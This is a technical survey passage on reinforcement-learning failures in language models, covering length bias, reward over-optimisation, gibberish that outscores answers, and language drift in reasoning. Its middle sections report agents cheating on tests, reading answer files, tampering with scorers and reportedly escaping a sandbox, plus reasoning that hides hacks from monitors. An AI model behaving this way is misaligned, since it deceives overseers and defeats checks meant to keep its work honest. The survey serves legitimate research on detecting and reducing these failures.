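GRPO divides each answer's update by the number of tokens in it. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6, each token gets −0.006 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.00006 when it is 10,000. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised much less per token than short ones, which can teach the model to write longer answers when it is wrong. Among right answers, the same division favours shorter ones.

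Dividing by length also breaks the link between the token objective and the true average reward. When Zheng and colleagues added length division to their stable method, accuracy fell but training did not collapse. Length bias is therefore better established as a cause of poor results than of collapse. It could still contribute to collapse indirectly, because longer answers accumulate more mismatch. Qi and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that removes the length bias.

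Samples become stale when developers try to speed up training. Generating long answers takes most of the time, so developers often produce a large batch and divide it into several updates. If 8,192 answers are divided into eight updates of 1,024 each, the last update uses answers from a policy seven updates old. Some systems also update the weights while the model is still writing, so several versions of the policy contribute to one answer.

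The Qwen team tried two, four and eight updates per batch. With two or four, leaving out either clipping or routing replay made training collapse early. With two, replaying the experts that the training program had chosen under the old weights worked best. With four or eight, replaying the generating program's choices worked better, and with eight, replaying the training program's choices could not keep training stable. Stable runs reached similar peak scores with and without stale samples.

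According to Marek and Ryabinin, corrections that work against stale samples, such as PPO's clipping, fail against numerical mismatch between the training and generating programs. Clipping usually compares the training program's new probability with its own old one, so it doesn't account for the different probability that the generating program used.

Trying to avoid waiting for long answers can also distort the training data. Generation took more than 90% of the training time for ERNIE 5.0, and a few very long answers can hold up a whole batch. One method stops generating as soon as it has enough finished answers and completes the others later. The model then trains first on short answers, which usually belong to easier questions, so the difficulty of the data rises and falls during the run. ERNIE's developers instead generate answers for future batches while they wait, but train on the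 questions in their original order.

Some failures reinforce themselves. In the LongCat-Next run, mismatch let a few garbled tokens into the training data. When an answer containing them received a high reward, training made those tokens more likely, so more of them appeared in the next batch. Entropy rose, which made unlikely tokens more common, and the mismatch grew with it. Long answers were affected most because they gave the errors more chances to occur.

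Agents that act over many turns can enter the reverse loop, in which variety disappears. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained language models on simple games such as Sokoban. The agents reasoned in varied ways at first, but later repeated the same phrases whatever the state of the game, a pattern the researchers named the "Echo Trap". The spread of rewards among attempts fell before the average reward did, and the gradient norm then spiked.

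GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns trivial differences in reward into large advantages. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues made training more stable by keeping only the starting positions where rewards varied most.

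## Reward hacking when any text is allowed

A training run can stay numerically stable and still produce bad text if the bad text scores well. Training makes high-scoring text more likely whether or not the score is accurate, so reward hacking doesn't require the model to understand the reward or plan a deception.

A reward program can also score actions on a fixed menu wrongly, but people can check a menu. Someone could read all 27 prompts that one edit to a six-phrase instruction can produce and compare their scores with their quality. Nobody can check every possible free-form text this way, and a program that scores any text will be badly wrong about some of it.

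### How optimisation selects errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss a simple model of the problem. Suppose a text's proxy score $\hat X$ is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. The expected quality of a text with the score $\hat x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

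If quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.25, then on average 80% of a high score comes from quality and 20% from error. The best-scoring of 10 texts has an average score of 1.72, of which 0.34 is error. With 1,000 texts, the top score averages 3.62, of which 0.72 is error, so a wider search tends to pick texts with larger errors.

The winner out of 1,000 is still better than the winner out of 10. In this model, more search never lowers true quality, though it raises quality by less than it raises the score. True quality can fall only if the errors follow a different pattern, for example if the largest ones occur in unusual texts that nobody included when building the reward.

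Suppose one rollout in a million is worthless but outscores every good answer. A set of 100 rollouts to choose from will almost never include one, but a training run of 5.3 million, the number used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. The update then makes that text more likely in later batches. Training may also reach such text gradually, if slightly garbled text scores slightly better than clean text.

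As with good texts, what matters is what the policy can reach, and a fluent starting model gives most exploits a negligible probability.

### The over-optimisation curve

Tracking true quality during training would take many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

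The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the gold score would peak at a divergence of about 20 and return to its starting value at about 148.

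Drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gave a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a proxy did little better than chance. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence that more capable policies do not always hack more. The set-up probably understates the problem in one respect, because the proxies learned from the gold model's labels and any error the two shared would go unnoticed.

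These models are now several generations old, but later work found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A parabola in $d$ fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied it but found no explicit law.

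### Repetition and length

Sentiment classifiers illustrate the simplest kind of exploit. Suppose a classifier gives each "great" in a review one point, gives neutral words none, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. It would assign a 95% probability of being positive to a natural 20-word review that contains "great" three times and is otherwise neutral, and a probability above 99.9999% to "great" repeated 20 times. A neural classifier uses the context of each word and is harder to fool, but it was also trained on real reviews, which hardly ever repeat one word 20 times.

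Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, it can turn a gain of less than five percentage points into a large advantage.

Length is a subtler case because longer answers are often more thorough. Reward models can learn this correlation and favour long answers whatever their quality. In the 2024 study of direct methods, correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation continued and may have become worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on length.

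### Gibberish that outscores good answers

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can prefer obviously meaningless text. Its main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

The attack starts with a language model that writes ordinary answers. A fixed table then replaces each token with another, which turns the answer into gibberish before the reward model scores it. GRPO trains the language model on that score, with no KL penalty. One version of the table shuffles the vocabulary at random. The other looks up one model's token IDs in a different model's vocabulary.

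The table below gives average scores on 100 prompts and the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The second reward model is Qwen-based and from the same family.

| Text | Llama-based: score | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based: score | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Trained, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |
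| Trained, other model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. A string of code terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages, scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models don't simply give high scores to strange text. The high-scoring strings are rare, and finding them took optimisation. Before training, the Llama-based model gave the shuffled answers an average score of −18.15, and only 1.1% of them outscored GPT-5.

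The score also depended on having the whole string. In the version that used another model's vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens averaged about 7, well below GPT-5's score, while all 2,048 averaged above 30. The test doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the particular tokens at the end.

The substitution table helped the search by making gibberish the easiest output for the attacking model. In an ordinary run, the policy starts out writing fluent text and gives such strings almost no probability. The experiment therefore shows that a top-ranked reward model has enormous errors, but it does not show how often ordinary training would find them.

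### Verifiers and rubrics

Verifiable rewards avoid learned preferences, but the check may use a language model when a correct answer can take many forms, such as "0.5" and "one half". Zhang and colleagues describe earlier studies in which adding the word "Solution", or even a single colon, led language-model judges to give high scores regardless of the answer's quality. Empty characters and malformed tokens exposed similar weaknesses in verifiers used for reinforcement learning. People mostly designed these inputs by hand, so the studies show that the weaknesses exist, but not that a policy would discover them in training.

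For stories or medical advice, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria to score. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s$ is the judge's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. They describe hacking as overfitting to one brittle version of the rubric.

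In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observed reward hacking when they trained Qwen3-4B to write stories scored against a fixed rubric. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model levelled off within a few hundred steps and ended at 57.5% on a fiction benchmark. A measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Some stories also contained stray symbols, such as two underscores, a plus sign and a hash in the middle of an otherwise normal sentence about a reporter's career.

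In a further experiment, whose results resemble the 2022 curves more closely, Motwani and colleagues trained several models, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence. Scores on that criterion kept improving for all 200 steps, while overall story quality peaked near step 100 and then declined.

Their theory suggests why a judge can help at first and do harm later. For a reward based on comparing pairs of answers, a small update changes average quality in proportion to

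$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between the two answers and $q$ is the chance that the judge prefers the better one. Suppose most pairs differ by 0.1 and the judge is right about them 80% of the time. In the remaining pairs, one answer exploits the judge. These differ by 0.5, and the judge is right only 5% of the time. If exploits occur in 10% of pairs, the expression is about 0.005 and training still improves the stories. At 20% it is −0.021 and training makes them worse, even though the judge still picks the better answer in 65% of all pairs. Since training makes exploits more common, a run can cross from the first case into the second.

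Motwani and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the reward. Their judge ranks answers against one another instead of giving each a score. The rubric gains a new criterion every 100 steps, and the newest criterion carries half the total weight. The win rate on the fiction benchmark rose to 73.9%, and the repetition measure fell to 7.5, below the untrained model's. Professional annotators preferred the new model's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

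For fiction, most of the gain came from comparing answers. Comparisons without the changing rubric reached 69.6%, while the changing rubric with ordinary scores reached 55.7%. The changing rubric mattered more on health questions, where scores improved by 8.3% with a fixed rubric, 13.4% with a changing one, and 14.6% with a changing rubric and comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest that because medical criteria are more specific, a judge can score them reliably without comparing answers.

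### Passing the test without doing the task

In coding tasks, the reward usually comes from running the program on test cases. If the task is to sort any list of numbers but the tests use only three lists, a program can pass every test by recognising those lists and printing stored answers, without sorting anything. This is readable code, not gibberish, and a capable model could easily write it.

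Agents with a command line can also edit the tests or search for the answers. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how readily agents cheat to pass an automated check, in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

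Rejecting a teammate's cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents who saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected still went on to cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem where the record contained nothing to copy. On that problem, 70% of agents previously exposed to an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. Vaid tested models that were already trained, so these figures reflect what the agents read, not new training. During training, an accepted cheat would also change the model's weights.

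### Hacks written out in the prompt

Developers often look for hacks by reading a model's written reasoning, but hacks may not appear there. Penalising reasoning that refers to a shortcut can make hacks harder to detect, because the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning while still taking it.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, November 2026) applied GEPA, which improves a prompt without changing any weights, to tasks with flawed rewards. If the best way to score well is a hack, a successful prompt may have to explain it. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the prompts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B was the task model. For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same rewards with reinforcement learning.

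| Environment | Task | What the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint to a wrong answer | Following the hint where there is one |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to users with delusional or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI too much, but not with sceptical ones |
| Word Chain | Link two words through common phrases, then criticise the result | Leaving out the criticism, because the grader reads it and may mark phrases as invalid |

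The Hinted MMLU experiments used six kinds of hint. In one, the question came with fake grading code that contained the wrong answer. The best prompt for this hint told the model to follow such code regardless of the facts, because "complying with the validation function maximizes the reward". This prompt received a proxy reward of 0.90 but a true reward of only 0.38. The model followed the wrong hint on 98% of the hinted questions.

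For responses in which a model had hacked, Biddulph and Carroll measured how often the prompt or the reasoning stated the hack. Among models that hacked frequently, the optimised prompts stated it more often than the reasoning did in all three environments. In Targeted Sycophancy, the reasoning of the RL-trained models that hacked most stated it only 45% of the time.

That figure depends partly on the judge, which was GPT-5. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, it would rise to about 75%, still clearly below the figure for the prompts. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning samples and 4% of the prompts, because reasoning often describes an action without giving the motive, while a prompt usually gives a direct order.

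In three of the four versions of GEPA, Biddulph and Carroll instructed the prompt-writing model to find ways to exploit the reward, because the models otherwise seemed reluctant to suggest any. This makes the main result partly circular, so they also reported the results for the version without that instruction.

In Hinted MMLU, instructing GEPA to look for hacks made almost no difference to how often its prompts stated the hack. In the other two environments, GEPA found the hack much less often without the instruction, and only one of nine runs in each produced a hacking rate above 60%. In Word Chain, the prompts from that run stated the hack 32% of the time, compared with 93% for searches told to look for hacks and 1% for the reasoning of RL-trained models at similar hacking rates. Even without the instruction, prompts stated the hack more often than the reasoning of RL-trained models did,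 but the evidence for this outside Hinted MMLU is limited.

A prompt is also easier to correct than a set of weights. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro delete the parts of each prompt that encouraged the hack and keep the rest. On average this lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and reduced hacking. For Word Chain, with a description of the specific hack or only a general definition of hacking, the results were:

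| Prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of the hack | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. It failed in Word Chain because an instruction such as "Do NOT include critique" looks harmless to an editor who doesn't know that every user asks for critique.

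Deletion can also leave hints behind. One prompt described the model as a logic engine that interacts with a grading script, and this description alone made the model copy the script's answer more often. Another prompt included an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the model to support delusions with pseudoscience.

Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without writing out its reasoning, which puts reasoning monitors at a disadvantage. For a complicated coding exploit, they expect reasoning and prompts to be about equally revealing. A prompt also doesn't have to mention a hack that the task model already commits without being told to.

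If GEPA's prompt contains no exploit, the reward may still be unsafe, because GEPA can miss exploits. In two of the three environments, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached, though reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many responses from the task model. Showing GEPA high-scoring responses from a model already trained on the task can help. In Word Chain, this raised the final proxy reward by 0.18, which suggests that GEPA can help explain what a trained model has learned as well as search for exploits by itself.

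### How often current agents cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

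| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models cheat at such different rates that frequent cheating can't be inevitable when agents can act freely. The tracker doesn't show which differences in training or safeguards are responsible.

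Reward hacking rates also vary greatly between tests. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges that required finding a hidden string. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some models looked up published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files.

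In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. The institute uses a language model to review each run and treats the resulting estimates as lower bounds, because the reviewer can miss cases.

Telling models not to cheat reduced cheating in Kouremetis's test but didn't eliminate it. The strictest prompt, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got some of their passes by cheating, and four models cheated more with the added instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

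## Language mixing, illegible reasoning and language drift

A policy can also produce strange text that neither raises nor lowers its reward. When a program checks only the final answer to a problem, the model can write anything before it. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the correct answer, the expected reward is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

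When the reward depends only on the final answer, reasoning in English and reasoning that switches to Chinese halfway earn the same average reward if they lead to the correct answer equally often. The model writes ordinary language at first because it learned from human text. If an update then happens to make an odd word more likely without making the answers less accurate, the reward does nothing to reverse the change. Researchers call this movement of wording or word meanings away from ordinary human language "language drift".

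### Private meanings in early language games

Researchers first studied language drift in small networks that played games by sending each other messages. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, turned translation into such a game. They trained the players on natural language, then rewarded them only for success at the task, and the messages drifted away from natural language. Combining two constraints gave the best results. One favoured messages with high probability under a language model, which preserved English syntax, and the other tied messages to images, which preserved their meaning.

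*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) used a simpler game, in which a sender describes an object and a receiver reconstructs it. The starting language had exactly one word for each property. After joint training, the receiver reconstructed some objects correctly from messages that were wrong in that language. For example, if the sender says "red" for blue objects and the receiver learns to read "red" as blue, both get the full reward.

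Drift can affect grammar as well as meaning. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a captioning model on reward without a KL penalty, and the model stopped producing grammatical sentences. They also described a subtler kind, pragmatic drift. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) defines this as a gap between how a person interprets a message and how the speaker expects its listener to interpret it. The gap opens because speaker and listener adapt to each other.

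Shared meanings last longer if the players need them for more than one purpose. In a strategy game from *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021), one network told another which unit to build. For each kind of unit, the researchers measured the probability that the second network built something else. These probabilities summed to 2.98 after ordinary joint training and 1.98 after training on several tasks.

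These networks were tiny by today's standards, but a reasoning model is in a similar position. It writes its reasoning and then reads it to produce the answer, so only the model itself has to be able to use that text.

### Language mixing and its price

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. To make its successor more readable, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a language-consistency reward:

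$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

Fifty foreign words in 1,000 reduce the language reward from 1 to 0.95, a small change compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer. But GRPO compares the 16 answers to the same question with one another. If all 16 are correct and properly formatted, the language reward alone determines which ones training makes more likely.

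DeepSeek tested the effect of this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward, but its consistency stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores comparable and made coding scores slightly lower. The evidence in *DeepSeek-R1* that readable reasoning reduces accuracy is therefore a small loss on one of two benchmarks, in a model much smaller than R1-Zero, although later papers often cite the paper for this claim.

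Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured language mixing at successive stages of training. They gave each model 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and counted the answers that switched between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas.

| Model | Latest kind of training | Answers that switch language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction | 14.8% |
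| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Verifiable rewards | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Verifiable rewards | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with a language-consistency reward | 27.1% |

When the problems were in English, none of these models switched languages in more than 0.6% of answers. Training on verifiable rewards is associated with more mixing, but R1-Zero mixed less than R1, the opposite of what DeepSeek reported. Li and colleagues suggest that this discrepancy may have arisen because they always took the most likely next token instead of sampling.

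In saved copies of a smaller model from different points in its training, language mixing increased with the number of steps. Within a group of answers to the same question, the mixed ones were more often correct, so GRPO made mixing more likely. In this case the reward did favour mixing indirectly, because it favoured correct answers.

To test whether language mixing helps, Li and colleagues blocked English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese questions. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on a set of 500 problems. But it improved on fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination, so switching to English sometimes hurts. Using a small classifier to predict when a switch would help raised accuracy by 2.92 percentage points.

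Blocking words at test time doesn't show what a model would lose if it had trained in one language throughout. The block forces a model that usually mixes languages to produce text it would rarely generate, and that disruption may account for some of the 5.6 points.

Models also tend to switch languages more in one direction than the other. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that as GRPO training proceeds, reasoning reverts to the language that dominated the model's original training data, and performance drops severely in languages with little data. Li and colleagues saw far more switches from Chinese to English than from English to Chinese.

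A better-designed reward might keep responses in the language of the question without losing accuracy. In *Think Natively* (2025), models called M-Thinker learned from rewards for both accuracy and language. After two rounds of training, they gave correct answers in the language of the question more often than their starting models gave correct answers in any language. But *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker's reasoning was often poor and full of Chinese and English words. The language reward came from an automatic detector that passed or failed each response as a whole, and a response could pass with enough cues from the right language. This is ordinary reward hacking, and it means a high language consistency score doesn't guarantee readable text.

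### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that leading reasoning models sometimes produced apparent nonsense before reaching valid answers. One passage from DeepSeek-R1 began "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts". Sullivan and Koller (2026) reported in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that removing the illegible parts made accuracy considerably worse, so the model seemed to use text that people could not read.

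The evidence on R1 has since become much weaker. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different company hosting the model. The model answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored how illegible its reasoning was.

| | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
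| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the new host, no answer scored above 5 for illegibility, and even the few that scored 5 were understandable. On questions where the original reasoning had been highly illegible on average, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new ones. A badly configured server therefore seems to have produced much of R1's gibberish. Jose accepted this argument in a reply and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

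Jose still considers it informative that models get some use out of the illegible parts. The two findings are compatible, since garbled reasoning can be better than none and worse than clear reasoning. However, the removal test also leaves the model with unusual text, so accuracy could fall even if the missing pieces contributed nothing.

Other measurements from 2026 are mixed. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Panfilov and colleagues that also found text illegible to humans in the internal reasoning of leading models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models can use the reasoning of stronger ones. They gave two small models progressively longer parts of 84,396 reasoning chains from 12 models and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer.

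More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for usefulness. But high accuracy doesn't require reasoning that others can't use. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third and fourth for accuracy, and first and third for usefulness. A low usefulness rank doesn't prove language drift, because reasoning in perfect English can skip steps that a weaker model needs.

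*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates these two problems. It defines legibility as whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage as whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to produce the same output.

Reasoning can also be readable without revealing which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by how much including it changed the chance of a correct answer. They then trained a model to predict importance from the text. Its predictions improved strongly for incorrect responses but remained far from perfect for correct ones.

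### Ordinary words with new meanings

The clearest parallel to the early language games comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied its reasoning during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). Early in the run, the model rarely used words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever was monitoring or grading it, rather than something in the task.

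Finding these terms took extensive manual review because a sentence that uses one, such as "scoreboard", looks normal. GPT-5 used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. Such reasoning can mislead readers more easily than gibberish, which they would recognise as a sign that something is wrong.

A milder kind of drift appears in text written for users. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land". This means only owners can merge.

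### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller set out to prove that training on verifiable rewards can cause drift by itself. They compare a model $\pi$ with an idealised distribution $P$ of what people would write, and define drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\log\frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right].$$

This is a KL divergence averaged over questions. It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any text a person might write.

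Their first theorem is that drift has no upper limit when reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers. They prove this by constructing a policy that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the most likely correct answer. Mixing more and more of this policy into the starting model never lowers the expected reward, while drift grows without limit.

The second theorem shows that drift does have a finite upper limit in supervised training, where a model learns to reproduce given solutions. The solutions come from a fixed distribution, and a model that stopped giving probability to that distribution's text would get a worse training score. The theorem assumes that the distribution gives every possible text some probability and that the training score never gets worse.

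According to the third theorem, for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't both prevent drift and maximise reward, so keeping the most capable models' reasoning readable would mean accepting lower reward.

Sullivan and Koller stress that the first theorem shows only that drift is possible. They define a "training run" as any sequence of policies whose expected reward doesn't fall, so the sequence in the proof can jump straight to a policy that no real run would find. Actual training has to sample the strange text first, and it tends to stay near its starting point. The limit in the second theorem is finite but may be enormous, because it depends on the largest ratio, for any one text, between its probability in human language and its probability in the training data. A particular supervised run can therefore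 drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run.

The third theorem is weaker than it sounds because its measure of drift also counts the loss of human mistakes. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time and incorrectly 10% of the time, always in plain English. A policy writes the same solutions in the same words, but makes the wrong ones rarer:

| Wrong solutions | Drift |
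|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| One in a million | 1.06 |
| None | Infinite |

This policy writes only readable text, yet its drift becomes infinite as the policy reaches perfect accuracy. So the theorem, though true, doesn't imply that better models must become harder to read.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone would satisfy the theorem. They reply that, on a problem people usually get wrong, a correct answer after typical human reasoning would show that the reasoning no longer had its usual meaning. But a policy can also write correct reasoning that few people would come up with and many could follow, as the author of a new mathematical proof does.

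They did not test the third theorem, and it gives no estimate of how much a given limit reduces reward. In the 2019 translation game, constraints on language improved performance, so a limit can also increase reward in practice.

### Reading unfinished reasoning

The experiment in the same paper tests a narrower idea, that drift occurs when a task requires behaviour the starting model doesn't already have. Sullivan and Koller trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, either by imitating the dataset's written solutions or by using DAPO with a reward for correct answers. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

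The untrained models often answered the question and then invented another one. The researchers therefore recorded how many responses had a correct first or last answer.

| Model | Correct before training (first or last answer) | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% |

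Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two-thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more.

To measure legibility, the researchers cut each chain of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small instruction-tuned models read each truncated chain without the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as correct if it matched the original model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The next table gives the area between the legibility curves for the two training methods. Negative numbers mean reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning.

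| Comparison | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models reading, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Other models reading, equal accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Same model and method with other seeds, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Same model and method with other seeds, equal accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Less accurate models may write more confused reasoning, so the second row compares the two methods at matched accuracy. The result hardly changed. The last two rows test whether runs that differ only in random seed develop a common way of writing. For Llama and Gemma, runs were worse at interpreting each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, and Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. However, the supervised runs had an advantage in this test because they had all copied the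 same written solutions.

That advantage may also affect the main result. GSM8K's solutions are short and get to the numbers quickly, and the readers had probably been trained on similar text. After reinforcement learning, Llama's reasoning was wordier. On one problem about shoes, it began by restating that the shoes for John's three children were two pairs for each of his three children. The first half of such an answer gives a reader less information, even though the English is clear.

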